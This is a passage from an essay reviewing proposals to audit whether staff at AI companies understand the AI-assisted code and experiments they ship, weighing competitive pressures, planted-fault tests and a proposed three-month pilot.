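Lin and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the organisation. If people can't realistically understand what they oversee, the organisation should redesign their work, change their role or give the responsibility to someone who can carry it. They also warn that when an employer rewards speed above all, people learn to pass checks of understanding with as little effort as possible.

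Competition creates that incentive. A company that halts a release after a failed audit loses time to rivals that hold no audits. To avoid such delays, it could pay for fewer audits or press auditors to treat more gaps as minor. Bodkin and colleagues want the review board to watch for declining audit numbers and shifting standards, and they consider legal requirements that bind all competitors the strongest remedy. They also argue that company leaders have their own reasons not to lose control of their research. That is probably true, but the same leaders have already accepted a great deal of code that their staff say they did not read.

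### Whether people who can explain code catch its faults

Even if the audits work as intended, they might be of little use in predicting whether people will notice the next fault. Bodkin and colleagues present no evidence that teams who explain their work well find more of its errors. Oertel and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support for such a link, since participants found more faults in their own code than in code they had never seen, but part of that advantage came from memory.

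An engineer at the shop could explain the retry loop well without considering that a reply might be lost. The audit's standard for code requires people to explain edge cases and failures, so an auditor would expose this gap by asking what happens when no reply arrives. But the auditor would have had to think of the fault first, and the audit would then have worked as a very thorough code review of a single contribution.

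Bodkin and colleagues also describe a fictional team that passes an audit despite poor reasoning. An engineer got a strange result when testing a new model, ran the test again and reported only the second result. When questioned, the engineer could describe what had happened but admitted there was no justification for leaving out the first result. The auditors pass the team because its members understand their work and can see the weakness, and they recommend more rigorous analysis. Testing for ignorance rather than bad judgement gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it also means that a company could release a model based on a misleading test after everyone involved had passed the audit.

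*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that whether someone understands something well enough depends on why they need to understand it, and that a test should provide evidence suited to that purpose. An oral explanation only indirectly tests whether someone can find faults. Lin and colleagues suggest more direct tests for software engineers, including diagnosing a planted bug and tracing the cause of an incident, both without AI. Auditors could plant a fault in a copy of the team's code and give the team an hour to find it, much as reactor examiners simulate a failure. This would be particularly useful if AI weakens some skills more than others. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had used AI fell furthest behind on questions about debugging.

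### What a pilot could establish

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot at one leading AI company, in which two external auditors would carry out 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours on the pilot, mostly in meetings. Failures would not stop any releases. The auditors would grade each team independently before comparing notes, and the target would be at least 90% agreement on the grades for each subject and on whether there were minor gaps.

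High agreement would mean the auditors apply the same standard, but that standard could still be a poor measure of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues also accept that if the auditors found few gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed gaps.

A pilot could address this by controlling how some participants prepare. The auditors might question several teams about work they had done and several others about work they had only studied for two days with an agent's help, without being told which teams were which. If the auditors couldn't tell them apart, short notice would offer little protection against cramming. The organisers could then give both groups the same planted faults and see whether people with better grades found more of them.
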